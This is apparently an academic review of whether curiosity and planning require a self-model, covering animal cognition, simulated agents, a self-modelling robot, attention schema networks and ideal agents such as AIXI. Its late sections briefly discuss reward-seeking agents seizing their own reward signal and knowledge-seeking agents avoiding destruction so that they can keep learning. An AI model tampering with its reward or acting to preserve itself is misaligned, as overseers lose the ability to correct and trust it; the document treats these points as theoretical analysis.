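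The tag is still a self-model on the definition used so far, because it carries information about whether the animal has acted and guides what it does next. It belongs in the least demanding grade, along with the fly's prediction of how its own turn will shift the scene. The rat might not need a new mechanism for it. Newen and Montemayor point out that when an animal really moves, signals from its tendons follow the command to its muscles. An imagined movement would presumably involve something like the command but no signals from the tendons. If the rat's brain uses the absence of those signals as the tag, Self 0.1 is a new use of an old way of tracking one's own actions.

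This would make the proposal more believable and more modest. It explains why an animal that plans needs to track what it has actually done, but not how any animal came to think of the animal at the fork and the one with the strawberries as the same individual.

### Shopping after a large lunch

A person who shops right after a large lunch may still buy food for the evening because she knows she will be hungry by then. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis use the term "mental time travel" for both this kind of foresight and the reliving of past events. In their 2007 account, as Hills and Butterfill describe it, mental time travel requires autonoetic consciousness, concepts of self and time, and the ability to think about one's own thoughts. The shopper must also understand that her future self may want things she does not want now. A hungry rat choosing a path at a fork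 needs none of these abilities, because it already wants the food and will reach it in seconds.

Suddendorf and Corballis therefore think that looking far ahead requires self-awareness, and nearly all the evidence for such foresight comes from humans. Hills and Butterfill start from a simpler kind of foresight and suggest that autonoetic consciousness evolved from it. The two accounts can both be true, but neither explains how foresight like the rat's could have developed into foresight like the shopper's. The shopper has to represent one individual at two times with different wants, and getting better at keeping track of imagined food would not obviously produce that ability.

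Hills and Butterfill offer one piece of evidence for a link. People with damage to the hippocampus, which produces the rat's sweeps, often have difficulty imagining future events and seem to have a weaker sense of self, though they may keep general knowledge about the future. The same brain processes might therefore serve both abilities. But imagining future events and having a sense of self may both depend on memories of one's own past. Losing those memories would then damage both, even if neither had evolved from the other.

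It would help to know whether rats relive their past. *Introduction*, by Fitch, Allen and Roskies, opens a 2025 collection on why consciousness evolved and summarises two opposing views. Jonathan Crystal argues that rats remember what happened, where and when, as well as how they learned it, and that they can replay events in order. He infers that they experience something like mental time travel, which would let them later use information that had not seemed important at the time. Joseph LeDoux, much more cautiously, suggests that nonhuman mammals might have only vague states, like gut feelings, without being aware that they know something or that it happened to them. The rat's sweeps do not settle the matter, because a brain could replay a series of places in order without representing that the rat had been there.

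### Viruses and vegans

The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes looking ahead the very definition of self-consciousness. Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, begins with the observation that living things keep returning to a small number of states. A person gets up, drinks coffee and goes to work, and her body temperature stays near 37°C. To go on existing, she has to avoid states that would be very improbable for a creature like her. Friston measures this with a quantity called surprise:

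surprise = −log(probability of the event)

The less probable an event is for the creature, the more surprising it is. A body temperature of 20°C would be extremely surprising in this sense, whether or not anyone felt surprised. A virus also keeps its surprise low, but it responds only to what is happening now. Some creatures can choose between actions by working out how surprising the results are likely to be, which requires a model of the future. Friston says such a model has "temporal thickness".

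A creature's uncertainty is the average surprise it expects. A creature that minimises expected surprise will therefore act to find things out, for example by turning on the light in a dark room. Friston concludes that creatures that move around are self-conscious "if, and only if, they model the consequences of their actions". By this criterion, vegans are self-conscious, but viruses and natural selection are not. Natural selection selects among organisms that already exist, while a vegan selects among futures she has only imagined.

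On Friston's view, any creature that plans how to reduce its uncertainty would be both curious and self-conscious. This ties the two closely together, but only by making self-consciousness very easy to have. The rat at the fork would be self-conscious, and so would a simple program that calculates the expected information gain from pulling a lever, even if it doesn't represent itself as the one who will learn. The view also leaves out animals that explore without planning, such as a rat pup that sniffs around a corner on impulse.

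Later in the same paper, Friston adds that a self-conscious creature must also be able to distinguish itself from others, and he wonders whether a creature that cannot think about other minds would need the idea of a self at all. This second requirement fits badly with his "if, and only if", because a solitary planner that had never met another creature would meet the first requirement but might not meet the second. The second seems the better test because it requires the distinction between the two columns in the chimpanzee's table. It also brings Friston close to Humphrey's view that self-awareness is useful mainly for dealing with others.

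### The hot plate

Newen and Montemayor give looking ahead a narrower role. They distinguish three forms of consciousness, each with its own function, and illustrate them with a person holding a very hot plate. In basic arousal, pain acts as an alarm, and she drops the plate. General alertness lets her direct her attention and weigh the consequences, so she may hold on because dropping the plate could get her fired. In reflexive consciousness, she is aware of herself or others as having beliefs, desires and emotions. She might then hold on because she wants people to admire how much pain she can stand.

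Newen and Montemayor think that the main function of reflexive consciousness is long-term planning that takes minds into account, including one's own. Someone who is aware that she wants to go to Hamburg at the weekend can restrain the desire or compare it with others, whereas someone who merely has the desire may just go. This awareness also helps people manage their reputations, which Newen and Montemayor think some apes do as well.

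On this view, looking ahead does not always require self-awareness. The person who worries about being fired is already thinking about the consequences of her actions, which requires only general alertness. This seems more accurate than Friston's definition, because the rat can then plan its route to the strawberries without being self-conscious, and only plans that depend on what someone will think or want require self-awareness.

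However, Newen and Montemayor's evidence from other animals does not fit this function very well. They cite the mirror test and Hampton's experiment, in which monkeys could decline a memory test, as signs of reflexive consciousness. Neither involves long-term planning. A monkey that declines a test is dealing with the next few seconds. If these animals do have reflexive consciousness, they apparently do not use it for what Newen and Montemayor consider its main purpose.

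That would be possible if the ability first evolved for something else. Fitch and colleagues sort the proposed functions of consciousness into preparing for the future, choosing between competing needs in the present, and making sense of the past. They expect many of these proposals to be right about different parts of consciousness. They also illustrate how a function can change with the example of feathers, which dinosaurs had before any of their descendants could fly. Feathers therefore cannot have first evolved for flight, though birds now use them to fly. People may likewise depend on self-awareness to plan their lives although their ancestors acquired it for another reason.

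## Simulated evolution and machines that model themselves

Researchers can evolve simple controllers on a computer, search for the rewards that best help an artificial animal survive, and build machines that model themselves. Such experiments can test whether a supposed advantage of self-representation exists and what it depends on. They don't establish what happened to any real ancestor, and nobody can rerun ape evolution from the Miocene to see whether heavy apes would again come to represent themselves.

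### Balancing a pole

Kwon and Choe (2008), in *Internal State Predictability as an Evolutionary Precursor of Self-Awareness and Agency*, start from the idea that a person can predict her own actions much better than anyone else's. They think this gives her the sense that she is the author of her actions, from which self-awareness could have developed. If so, an ancestor's internal activity first had to be regular enough to predict, so they asked whether such regularity is useful before there is any self-awareness.

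Their simulated creature was a cart carrying an upright half-metre pole that could fall in any direction. A small neural network received the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of tilt, and pushed the cart around a floor three metres square to keep the pole up. The network had three neurons between its inputs and outputs, which also received their own previous activity. Kwon and Choe treated these neurons' activity as the creature's internal state.

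They evolved the networks in populations of 50, recombining and mutating the connections and scoring each network only by how long it kept the pole up. This produced about 130 successful controllers. For each one, they trained a separate network to forecast each neuron's next value from its last four. A forecast counted as correct if its error was at most 10% of that neuron's range. In the ten most predictable controllers, 95.6% of the forecasts were correct on average, compared with 31.7% in the ten least predictable.

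Both groups had balanced the pole well during evolution, when it started about half a degree off vertical in each direction. Kwon and Choe then started it at 4.0 degrees in one direction and 2.9 in the other, and the predictable group did better. They report this result only as a chart, without averages or a significance test, so it is hard to say how reliable the difference is. They did rule out that the predictable controllers just moved the cart in simpler ways, because the movements of the cart and pole were about equally predictable in both groups.

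However, the network that made the forecasts was separate from the creature. Kwon and Choe used it to measure the controllers, which never received its forecasts or acted on them. Something can be easy to predict without predicting itself, as a metronome is. The experiment therefore suggests that being predictable helps, but it does not show that predicting oneself helps.

Another plausible explanation doesn't involve selves. In the less predictable controllers, the neurons' activity was abrupt and jittery. Such a network may react very differently to slightly different angles, so it would be more likely to fail from a new starting position. To test their idea directly, Kwon and Choe would have to let some controllers predict their own activity and use the predictions, then compare them with controllers of the same size that couldn't.

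Kwon and Choe make a useful point about how evolution might come to favour a trait like predictability. Selection could not have favoured it in the original conditions, because it made no difference to fitness until conditions became harsher. But they did not breed from the controllers that coped best with the steeper angles, so they did not show that predictability would spread, let alone that it would lead to self-awareness.

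### Choosing rewards by their results

Another approach is to let selection act on what an agent finds rewarding. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an agent's reward from its fitness. The agent learns during its lifetime to get as much reward as it can. Its fitness is how well it actually does, which in their experiments means how much it eats. The obvious reward function would give the agent a reward for eating and nothing else. They instead searched for the best one:

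best reward function = the one whose learners have the highest average fitness across many possible worlds

In one of their worlds, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms. Two of the four corners hold a box each, and the corners used vary between lifetimes. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. An open box closes again after about ten steps on average.

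The most revealing version of the experiment lasted 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, which based rewards on whether the agent was hungry and whether the boxes were open, closed or just opening. The table compares the best of these with the best function that rewarded only eating.

| Agent's situation | Best reward function | Best reward for eating alone |
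|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box just opening | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box just opening | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When the agent was rewarded only for eating, opening an empty box did not change its reward. With the best reward function, opening one briefly reduced the penalty for being hungry from 0.05 to 0.01, which kept the agent playing with the boxes during the half of its life when they were empty. By the time food appeared, it had learned where the boxes were and how to get from one to the other, so it ate more over its lifetime. Some other reward functions made the agent open the boxes even more often, but then it did not always stop to eat.

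The agent had never found food, so its play did not depend on expecting any. The benefit came later, and only the search over reward functions took it into account. This illustrates the earlier distinction between what a behaviour achieves over generations and what an individual animal expects from it. It is less clear that the agent was curious. Curiosity about something should fade as one learns about it, but the agent's reward for opening a box stays the same however well it knows the box.

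Singh and colleagues' other world comes closer to curiosity. A worm lies at the end of one of three corridors, where the agent cannot see it without going there. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. This time the search could combine only two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something the agent had not done recently:

novelty reward = 1 − 1 / (steps since the agent last took this action in this place)

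An action last taken two steps ago earns 0.5, and one last taken 100 steps ago earns 0.99. In the best combination, the novelty reward had a weight of 0.989 and eating had a weight of 0.147. Over 10,000 steps, agents with this combination ate an average of 409 worms. Agents that moved at random ate 61, and agents rewarded only for eating ate about one. The last group ate so little because their world-model predicted food wherever they had found it before, so they got stuck waiting for it. The agents with the best combination had the same faulty model, but the novelty reward kept them moving.

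Neither kind of agent was self-aware. The agent with the boxes could sense whether they were open and whether there was food beside it, but all it sensed about itself was its position and hunger, and it kept no record of what it knew. The novelty reward does need a record of the agent's own recent actions, which counts as a self-model in the broad sense used here, as a count of visits does. So animals could have evolved to like exploring without first evolving to represent themselves as themselves. But Singh and colleagues supplied the record and made novelty one of only two options. Their search shows that selection would favour such a reward if it were available, but not how an animal would first come to have it.

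### A robot that works out its own shape

In 2006 the computer scientist Josh Bongard and his colleagues Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a robot that explored in order to find out about itself. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. At the start, it had no information about how its parts fitted together. It worked this out in a cycle:

1. The robot makes a movement and records how its body tilts.
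2. Its software generates 15 simulated bodies that could explain everything it has recorded so far.
3. The software looks for a movement that would make the simulated bodies tilt in the most different ways.
4. The robot makes that movement, which rules out some of the simulated bodies, and the cycle begins again.

After 16 movements, the software took the simulated body that best fitted the evidence and used it to design a way of walking, which the real robot then tried.

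The third step resembles the method in which a curious agent seeks out situations where its models disagree, except that here the models are of the robot's own body. This robot does not need an accurate self-model to start with, because it builds one from what it learns by exploring.

Bongard and his colleagues compared this method with two others that used the same number of movements and about as much computing. In one, the robot made 16 random movements and the software analysed them together afterwards. In the other, the movements were also random, but the software analysed them as the robot went along. The researchers ran each method 30 times, then removed the lower part of one of the robot's legs and ran each method another 30 times.

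| Method | Correct body plan | Average error in length of broken leg |
|---|---|---|
| Random movements, analysed together | 7 of 30 | 5.6 cm |
| Random movements, analysed one by one | 8 of 30 | 4.6 cm |
| Movements chosen to separate the models | 13 of 30 | 2.2 cm |

Choosing movements well clearly helped, although even the best method got the body plan wrong more often than right. Nobody told the robot which leg had broken, but its task after the injury was still easier than it sounds, because it started from a good model of its intact body and the software could change only the lengths of the limbs, not how they joined.

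When the researchers used the best model to design 30 ways of walking, the real robot moved forward fairly consistently, though not as far as the model predicted. Thirty random patterns of movement did not consistently move it forward. With a revised model, the robot could also move forward after losing part of a leg.

These comparisons show which way of building a self-model works best, but they do not include a robot that tried to recover without one. The argument for having a self-model at all therefore relies on a comparison with earlier machines. According to Scientific American, Bongard said that earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of movements to recover from damage by trial and error. A planetary rover that tried this could damage itself further or fall off a cliff. His own robot still used trial and error, running about 250,000 simulations, but it made only 16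 physical movements to build its model.

A body model is therefore most useful to a machine that cannot risk many mistakes. Povinelli and Cant supposed the same of a heavy ape, which one bad mistake could kill. The robot makes their idea more believable because it shows that a body model can replace much dangerous practice, but it does not show that apes solved their problem this way.

Kwon and Choe call the robot "self-aware", but they also say it models its physical body and not a "conceptual self". The second description seems more accurate. The software looks for a body that would explain readings from tilt sensors, and it would do the same with another robot's readings.

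### Keeping track of one's own attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano applies similar reasoning to attention. A brain cannot process everything in detail, so it strengthens some signals and weakens others. Graziano and Webb (2017), in *From Sponge to Human*, point out that the brain uses a model of the body to control movement, and argue that it should also need a model of attention to control attention. This model, which they call the attention schema, keeps track of where attention is, how it moves and what effects those movements have.

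They also use the idea to explain why people think they are conscious. When someone looks at an apple, her brain contains a model of the apple, a model of herself and a model of her attention to the apple. The model of her attention leaves out the neurons and chemistry, because she does not need them to control her attention. It describes attention as something like a mental grasp of the apple, with no physical properties. If asked, she reports what the model contains, and says she has an inner experience that nobody could describe in physical terms.

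On this theory, a kind of self-model is very old. Graziano and Webb date the first selective strengthening of signals to more than half a billion years ago, soon after the first nervous systems. Central control of attention appeared around the time of the first vertebrates, about 520 million years ago. Graziano and Webb argue that some form of attention schema must have evolved along with attention, so almost every animal with a nervous system should have one. If they are right, curious animals have probably always had this kind of self-model.

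The weak point is the claim that good control needs a model. An ordinary thermostat keeps a house fairly warm without any model of the house, though one that could predict how slowly the rooms heat up would do better. The question is whether attention is easy enough to control without a model.

*The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) tested this with a simple video game. A ball falls down a grid of 100 pixels in ten steps, changing direction at an unpredictable point, and the agent has to catch it with a paddle. Random noise turns half of the other pixels black at every step, which makes the ball very hard to see. Only a square of nine pixels, the "spotlight" of attention, is free of noise. The agent controls both the paddle and the spotlight. It gains half a point for each step the spotlight is on the ball and loses half a point for each step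 it is not, so a perfect tracking score is 5.

A second grid, the agent's attention schema, showed it where its spotlight was. After 150,000 games, agents with the schema scored about 3.5 for tracking, compared with about 0.4 for agents trained without it. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers switched off the schema in agents that had learned to use it.

One could object that the researchers simply took away information the agent needed. Wilterson and Graziano reply that the information was still there, because the spotlight appears in the main grid as a clear patch surrounded by noise. This is true, but the agent would often see other patches that looked like its spotlight. A patch of nine noisy pixels has about a 2% chance of containing at most one black pixel, and there are dozens of places where this could happen. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network, or one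 with much more training, might have managed without the schema.

They also supplied the schema ready-made, so their experiment could not show whether an agent would develop one. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, gave an agent a second grid containing a black square that it could move freely. The square started each game in the same position as the spotlight, but the game did not link their movements after that, and the agent received no reward for matching them.

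The agent learned to use the square to keep track of its spotlight. It scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking, matching an agent with a ready-made schema, while an agent that trained without the square scored −0.39. The square showed the spotlight's position only roughly. Another network could locate the spotlight correctly 60% of the time from the main grid alone, and 81% of the time when it could also see the square.

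Piefke and colleagues made it fairly easy for the agent to discover this. The square was the same size as the spotlight, and both could move only straight or diagonally down. Unlike Wilterson and Graziano's agent, theirs also had no memory of earlier steps, so it had a greater need for something to mark its place. Piefke and colleagues suggest that a larger network or a memory might make the schema less important.

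### From one's own attention to someone else's

A model of its own attention might also help an agent understand others. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* describes this as a strong prediction of Graziano's theory, because the agent could use the same model to infer what another agent is attending to. This is close to Humphrey's idea that apes came to know their own minds because doing so helped them predict their companions.

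*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports some support for the prediction. Agents with an attention schema were better at classifying another agent's attention state and at a task in which two agents had to predict each other to paint a scene together. Simply making the networks more complex did not produce the same improvement.

In the same experiments, agents with a schema were easier for other agents to read. This gives predictability a use it did not have in Kwon and Choe's experiment, where the only observer was a measuring instrument. An agent that has to cooperate can benefit from being predictable to its partner, whether or not it can predict itself.

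These results support only part of Humphrey's idea, which covers wants such as hunger as well as attention. The agents also did not have to represent one state as "mine" and another as "yours" to classify them. But the experiments show that a model of oneself and skill at reading others can go together for reasons beyond both needing a large brain.

### When a self-model is worth having

Piefke and colleagues also varied the amount of noise and found that the schema made the most difference at intermediate levels, when the spotlight mattered but was hard to find. With no noise, the agent could see the ball anywhere and hardly needed the spotlight, while at maximum noise every pixel outside the spotlight was black, which made the spotlight obvious. In general, a self-model should help a system most when what it should do depends on something about itself that can change and that it cannot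 sense directly.

The other experiments fit this pattern reasonably well, as the table shows.

| Agent | What it had to keep track of | Could it sense this directly? | How did it do without a self-model of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole-balancer | The cart and the pole | Yes | Well, at least from easy starting angles |
| Worm-hunter | Where it had just been | No | Ate 61 worms at random, compared with 409 |
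| Four-legged robot | The shape of its body | No | Not tested |
| Ball-catcher | Where its spotlight was | Only partly | Much worse |

Haber and colleagues' agent has the same gap as the robot's row, since nobody tested it with the same reward but without its self-model. The ball-catcher provides the best evidence that a self-model improves control, but it was not curious, because its rewards came from the game and it used its schema to win points.

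The pattern suggests that self-models of this kind could evolve in many animals, because bodies grow and get injured, and an animal often cannot see the part of itself that has changed. An animal could have such a model without recognising the body as its own. For example, a fish that knows roughly how big it is can avoid a fight it would lose, even if it does not recognise itself in a mirror.

A self-model must also be useful enough to justify the energy it uses. When Piefke and colleagues set the noise to its maximum, the agent's square still carried information about the spotlight, although scrambling the square's movements did little harm. The agent spent no energy on keeping it, but an animal has to feed its neurons, so selection might gradually remove a self-model that had stopped being useful, as Povinelli thinks happened when gorillas came down from the trees.

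## Does a planner need a self in order to want anything?

The ball-catching agent's model of its attention helped it win rewards that its designers had chosen. A stronger claim is that an agent without a self could not want anything. If that is true, such an agent could not be curious either, since curiosity is a kind of motivation.

The best argument for the claim starts with a creature that can reason about its future. Suppose she is deciding whether to go hunting. She should hunt because she needs food, and she needs food because she will die without it. But why should she mind dying? Each answer invites another question, and reasoning alone never provides the last answer. This is the motivational regress, and the argument built on it has six steps:

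1. A planner can work out what each action would lead to, but this does not tell it which result to prefer.
2. If it values everything only for the sake of something else, it can never settle on a preference, so something has to matter to it without a further reason.
3. Evolution could not solve this by giving the planner one overall goal, such as leaving as many descendants as possible.
4. It used signals that simply seem good or bad to the planner, such as pain, hunger and pleasure.
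5. To make the planner gather firewood for the winter, these signals had to belong to something that would still be there in the winter. The planner therefore came to have a model of a lasting self, which became the centre of both control and value.
6. Once the planner took itself to be this self, the signals became *its* pain and *its* hunger, felt from the inside.

### Testing the steps

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The philosopher David Hume made a similar point in 1739, writing in a passage that *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) quotes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". But these steps show only that something must matter without a further reason. It need not be a feeling or concern the planner. A chess program plans many moves ahead in order to win, and it doesn't need a reason to prefer winning.

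The third step seems right about animals. No brain receives a signal of how many descendants the animal will leave, and each generation had to survive on its inherited drives while reasoning improved. Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward functions likewise favoured rewards for eating and novelty, although it judged the functions by a different measure. However, this limits the argument to creatures that evolved, because an engineer can give a machine a single fixed goal from the start.

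Some evidence for the fourth step comes from people with brain damage. In pain asymbolia, patients can tell that something is painful but it does not bother them, and they may do little to avoid injury. In akinetic mutism, patients are awake and can often understand speech, but they hardly move or talk. The psychologists Clay Holroyd and Nick Yeung describe a woman who said afterwards that she had followed conversations but felt no will to reply, because nothing mattered. The philosopher Walter Veit gives good and bad feelings a similar role in other animals, as a common currency for comparing their needs.

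These cases show that motivation depends on signals of good and bad. They are weaker evidence that the signals have to be felt. The damage removes a feeling and its influence on behaviour at the same time, so either loss could have caused the other.

The fifth step is the most important, but it supports the claim less well than it first appears to. In this argument, the planner's self is built from signals that already matter to the planner, so an animal must be able to want things before it has a self. The philosopher Philip Gerrans writes that people with pain asymbolia experience pain as happening to their body but not as theirs. If this is because the pain no longer matters to them, then a sense of ownership depends on motivation, whereas the bold claim needs motivation to depend on a sense of ownership.

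The remaining claim is about long-term planning. A person who stores firewood in July may need to represent herself as the one who will be cold, like the shopper who buys food for the evening just after a large lunch. But a squirrel buries nuts in autumn and may not represent itself in this way. The sixth step adds a claim about consciousness, which doesn't affect whether the first five explain motivation.

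### Hunger as a distance

The simplest way to test whether wanting needs a self is to build something that is moved by its own needs and look inside it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe such an agent mathematically. Its body has a set point for each thing it has to regulate, such as its blood sugar or temperature. The agent's drive is its distance from the set points, and its reward is any fall in that distance:

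reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the set point for energy is 100, the agent's level is 60, and a piece of food adds 20. Eating the food reduces the agent's distance from the set point from 40 to 20, so the reward is 20. If the agent eats the same food when its level is already 100, its level rises to 120 and the reward is −20.

This version is too simple, because food brings the same reward at 60 as it does at 80, whereas real animals value food more when they are hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a more flexible formula:

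drive = (sum of |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum covers everything the body regulates. The theory fits animals best when *n* is greater than *m* and both are greater than 1. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, for example, the drive for a single need is the square of the distance. Eating at 60 cuts the distance from 40 to 20, which brings a reward of 40² − 20², or 1,200, while eating at 80 brings only 400.

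Defenders of the regress also argue that when two drives conflict, something above them has to decide between them, either a further goal, which restarts the regress, or something the planner feels. With the formula, the agent can decide by adding up its deficits. Suppose it is 40 short of energy and 20 short of water, and can have 20 of one or the other. Eating reduces its drive from about 1,649 to 566, a reward of roughly 1,084. Drinking reduces it to 1,600, a reward of about 49, so the agent eats. One could call the sum of its deficits a further goal, but the agent only has to calculate it, so the regress would stop there.

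An agent like this behaves as if it cared about its future. Suppose it can go straight from 60 to 100, or fall to 20 first and then recover to 100. The direct route brings a reward of 40. The detour brings −40 and then 80, which also adds up to 40, so an agent that weighted all rewards equally would have no preference between the routes, even though the detour takes it close to starvation. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%, the detour is worth only −40 + 72 = 32, and the agent takes the direct route. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with any discounting of this kind, maximising reward and staying as close as possible to the set points require the same behaviour.

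It can also learn to prepare for trouble. When experimenters gave animals a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue, the animals' temperature fell a good deal on the first day and hardly at all by the eighth. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same because warming up early kept it closer to its set point over the following day. This falls well short of storing firewood, since the agent had been through the same sequence many times. But it shows that an agent can act on a need it does not yet have without any idea of a future self.

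The agent's record of its energy level is a self-model in the broad sense, but nothing in the agent represents the level as its own. Gershman points out that one can redraw the agent's boundary so that hunger becomes part of its surroundings, like the weather. The numbers and the agent's behavior stay the same, which suggests that its motivation doesn't depend on treating the hunger as its own.

Homeostatic rewards cannot explain curiosity by themselves. An agent at its set points can only lose reward by using energy, and the formula gives a well-fed rat no reason to cross an electrified floor to look at a new place.

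### What a good regulator has to contain

Someone who thinks a planner needs a self might reply that an agent cannot keep its body stable without a model of that body. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that seems to prove this. Keramati and Gutkin quote its conclusion, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and infer that an animal must learn a model of its environment, whether explicit or implicit. A hungry animal regulates its own body, so the theorem might seem to require the animal to model itself as well.

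The word "model" has an unusually weak meaning here. Conant and Ashby consider a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to them, and an outcome that depends on both. A regulator is good if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two different ways. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, it could reduce the variation by sticking to one. If they lead to the same outcome, it doesn't need both. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to the same state in the same way.

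That is all the modelling the theorem requires. For example, a greenhouse window might close when the air outside is cold, open halfway when it is mild, and open fully when it is hot. Its position depends only on the weather, so in Conant and Ashby's sense the window is a model of the weather. If one position were best in all weathers, a window fixed in that position would also count as a model.

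The theorem applies only to regulators that are both as good and as simple as possible, and few animals can be either. It does not show that a regulator must learn or contain a separate structure that predicts anything. Applied to a body, it implies that an animal that shivers when cold and sweats when hot is a model of its own temperature. This is the simplest kind of self-model, and it does not support the idea that the animal must know that the temperature is its own.

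### An ideal agent that wants only to know

The theory of ideal agents ignores practical limits such as computing time, so it offers a purer test of whether curiosity needs a self. The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes an agent that assumes only that its environment has some structure to exploit.

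AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about how its environment might work. As Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, it weights them by their simplicity:

initial weight of a hypothesis = 2^(−length of its shortest description in bits)

A hypothesis that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 12 bits gets 1/4,096. AIXI revises the weights as it observes the results of its actions, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build it, because no computer could work through all the hypotheses. Even for a version with strict limits, computing time doubles with each extra bit of program length allowed.

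AIXI needs somebody to provide its rewards. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, removed the rewards and gave the agent the single goal of exploring its world as well as possible. His first agent valued improbable observations. This works in a world without chance, because there only the agent's ignorance makes an observation uncertain. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that noise distracts such an agent when the world does involve chance. The coin-toss screen traps an agent rewarded for prediction error in the same way.

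*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) solves this by making expected information gain the agent's goal. It proves that the agent does not treat noise as information and that it eventually learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take.

Knowledge has an advantage over reward as a goal. An agent that wants reward may find it easiest to seize control of the reward signal, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain. Orseau explains in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that an agent cannot fake new knowledge because it already knows anything it would plant for itself to find. He adds that seeking knowledge is different from wanting to predict everything correctly. An agent that wanted only correct predictions could jump into a hole where nothing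 ever changed and be right forever, but a knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing by doing so.

On the definition used here, this agent is about as curious as anything could be, since information is the only thing it values. It is also a planner, and the regress doesn't arise because it plans without working out why information matters. The objection that it merely calculates how to get information, without really wanting it, depends on what "really wanting" means. If it means having a feeling about the information, then the claim that wanting requires an inner life is true by definition, and no machine could be a counterexample.

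The agent's record of its own beliefs is a self-model in the broad sense, but the agent does not represent itself as one of the things in the world. In the standard formulation, the agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations back, and the process that chooses the actions is outside the environment. Orseau compares this to Descartes's dualism, which holds that the mind is separate from the physical world.

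### Anvils and amnesia

An agent that is missing from its own model of the world can still partly foresee its own destruction. Orseau points out that its cameras and arms can belong to the environment even if its mind does not. The agent can then predict that a falling anvil would smash them, leaving it unable to observe or do anything.

A knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid anything that would destroy it, such as a falling anvil, because it could then learn nothing more. Suppose one experiment would yield 3 bits of information but wreck the agent's sensors, while another would yield 1 bit a day for ten days. If the agent looks ten days ahead, it picks the second. Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. So it protects itself in a way, but only because surviving lets it learn more.

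Curiosity can still be fatal to an agent designed never to overlook a better option. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) consider reward-seeking agents whose behaviour is guaranteed to approach the best possible in any computable environment. Given an assumption about the actual environment, they prove that such an agent will end up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Roughly, the agent can be certain it has not overlooked something better only if it keeps trying options it has not ruled out, and eventually one of them is a trap. A self-model would not obviously help, because the agent has to try the dangerous options to keep the guarantee. The result does not directly apply to agents that seek knowledge instead of reward.

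The standard formulation assumes that heat, drugs, ageing and hackers never change how the agent computes, and Orseau considers it fairly safe only as long as that holds. An agent that expects always to choose its actions in the same way will plan badly if someone is about to rewrite its program. Orseau and Mark Ring also studied agents whose environment can read and alter their memory. They found that such an agent generally has difficulty noticing the changes, just as a person with amnesia may not know what she has forgotten.

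### Does staying alive need a self?

Tampering gives the best support to a second argument for the self, which starts from survival in a hostile world. Predators, rivals and bad luck disrupt an agent's plans, so it has to keep adapting. Thinking takes time and energy, so it also has to decide what is worth thinking about. According to this argument, an agent can do both reliably only if it actively maintains a boundary between itself and everything else. Bacteria do this by keeping their chemistry steady, and bodies do it by using immune cells to destroy cells that turn cancerous. Companies do something similar when they reward employees who cooperate and dismiss those who don't.

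These examples make a good case that an agent needs to maintain itself, but a much weaker case that it needs a self in any sense relevant to self-awareness. A bacterium keeps itself going without representing itself, and homeostatic drives can do the same job in an animal. The argument mostly shows that an agent has to last over time, which things without a self, such as stones, also do.

However, a self-model can be useful in a hostile world. Security software often stores a short fingerprint of each of its own files and checks the files against these fingerprints to detect tampering. This information about itself makes the software harder to attack. But a self-model inside the system is as open to tampering as everything else there, so an intruder who alters both a file and its fingerprint will escape notice. Orseau and Ring found much the same problem with memory.

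### Putting the agent into its world

Orseau and Ring's own remedy, published in 2012, was to stop treating the agent as separate from its world. They start with a world that contains a block of computer memory and ask which initial setting of its bits would lead to the best expected future, according to some chosen measure. The world then runs whatever program those bits contain, and may copy, damage or rewrite it. Some settings would produce an intelligent agent, and others would produce something that does nothing, whatever happens around it.

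This removes the dualism but changes the question. AIXI's formula describes how an agent should choose its actions, while Orseau and Ring's describes which program a designer should install. The best program for a dangerous world might well include a model of its own hardware, so that it could back up its memory before a storm, or it might just have good habits. The equation is too hard to solve for anyone to find out which would work better. Orseau accepts this difficulty and attributes it to the real world.

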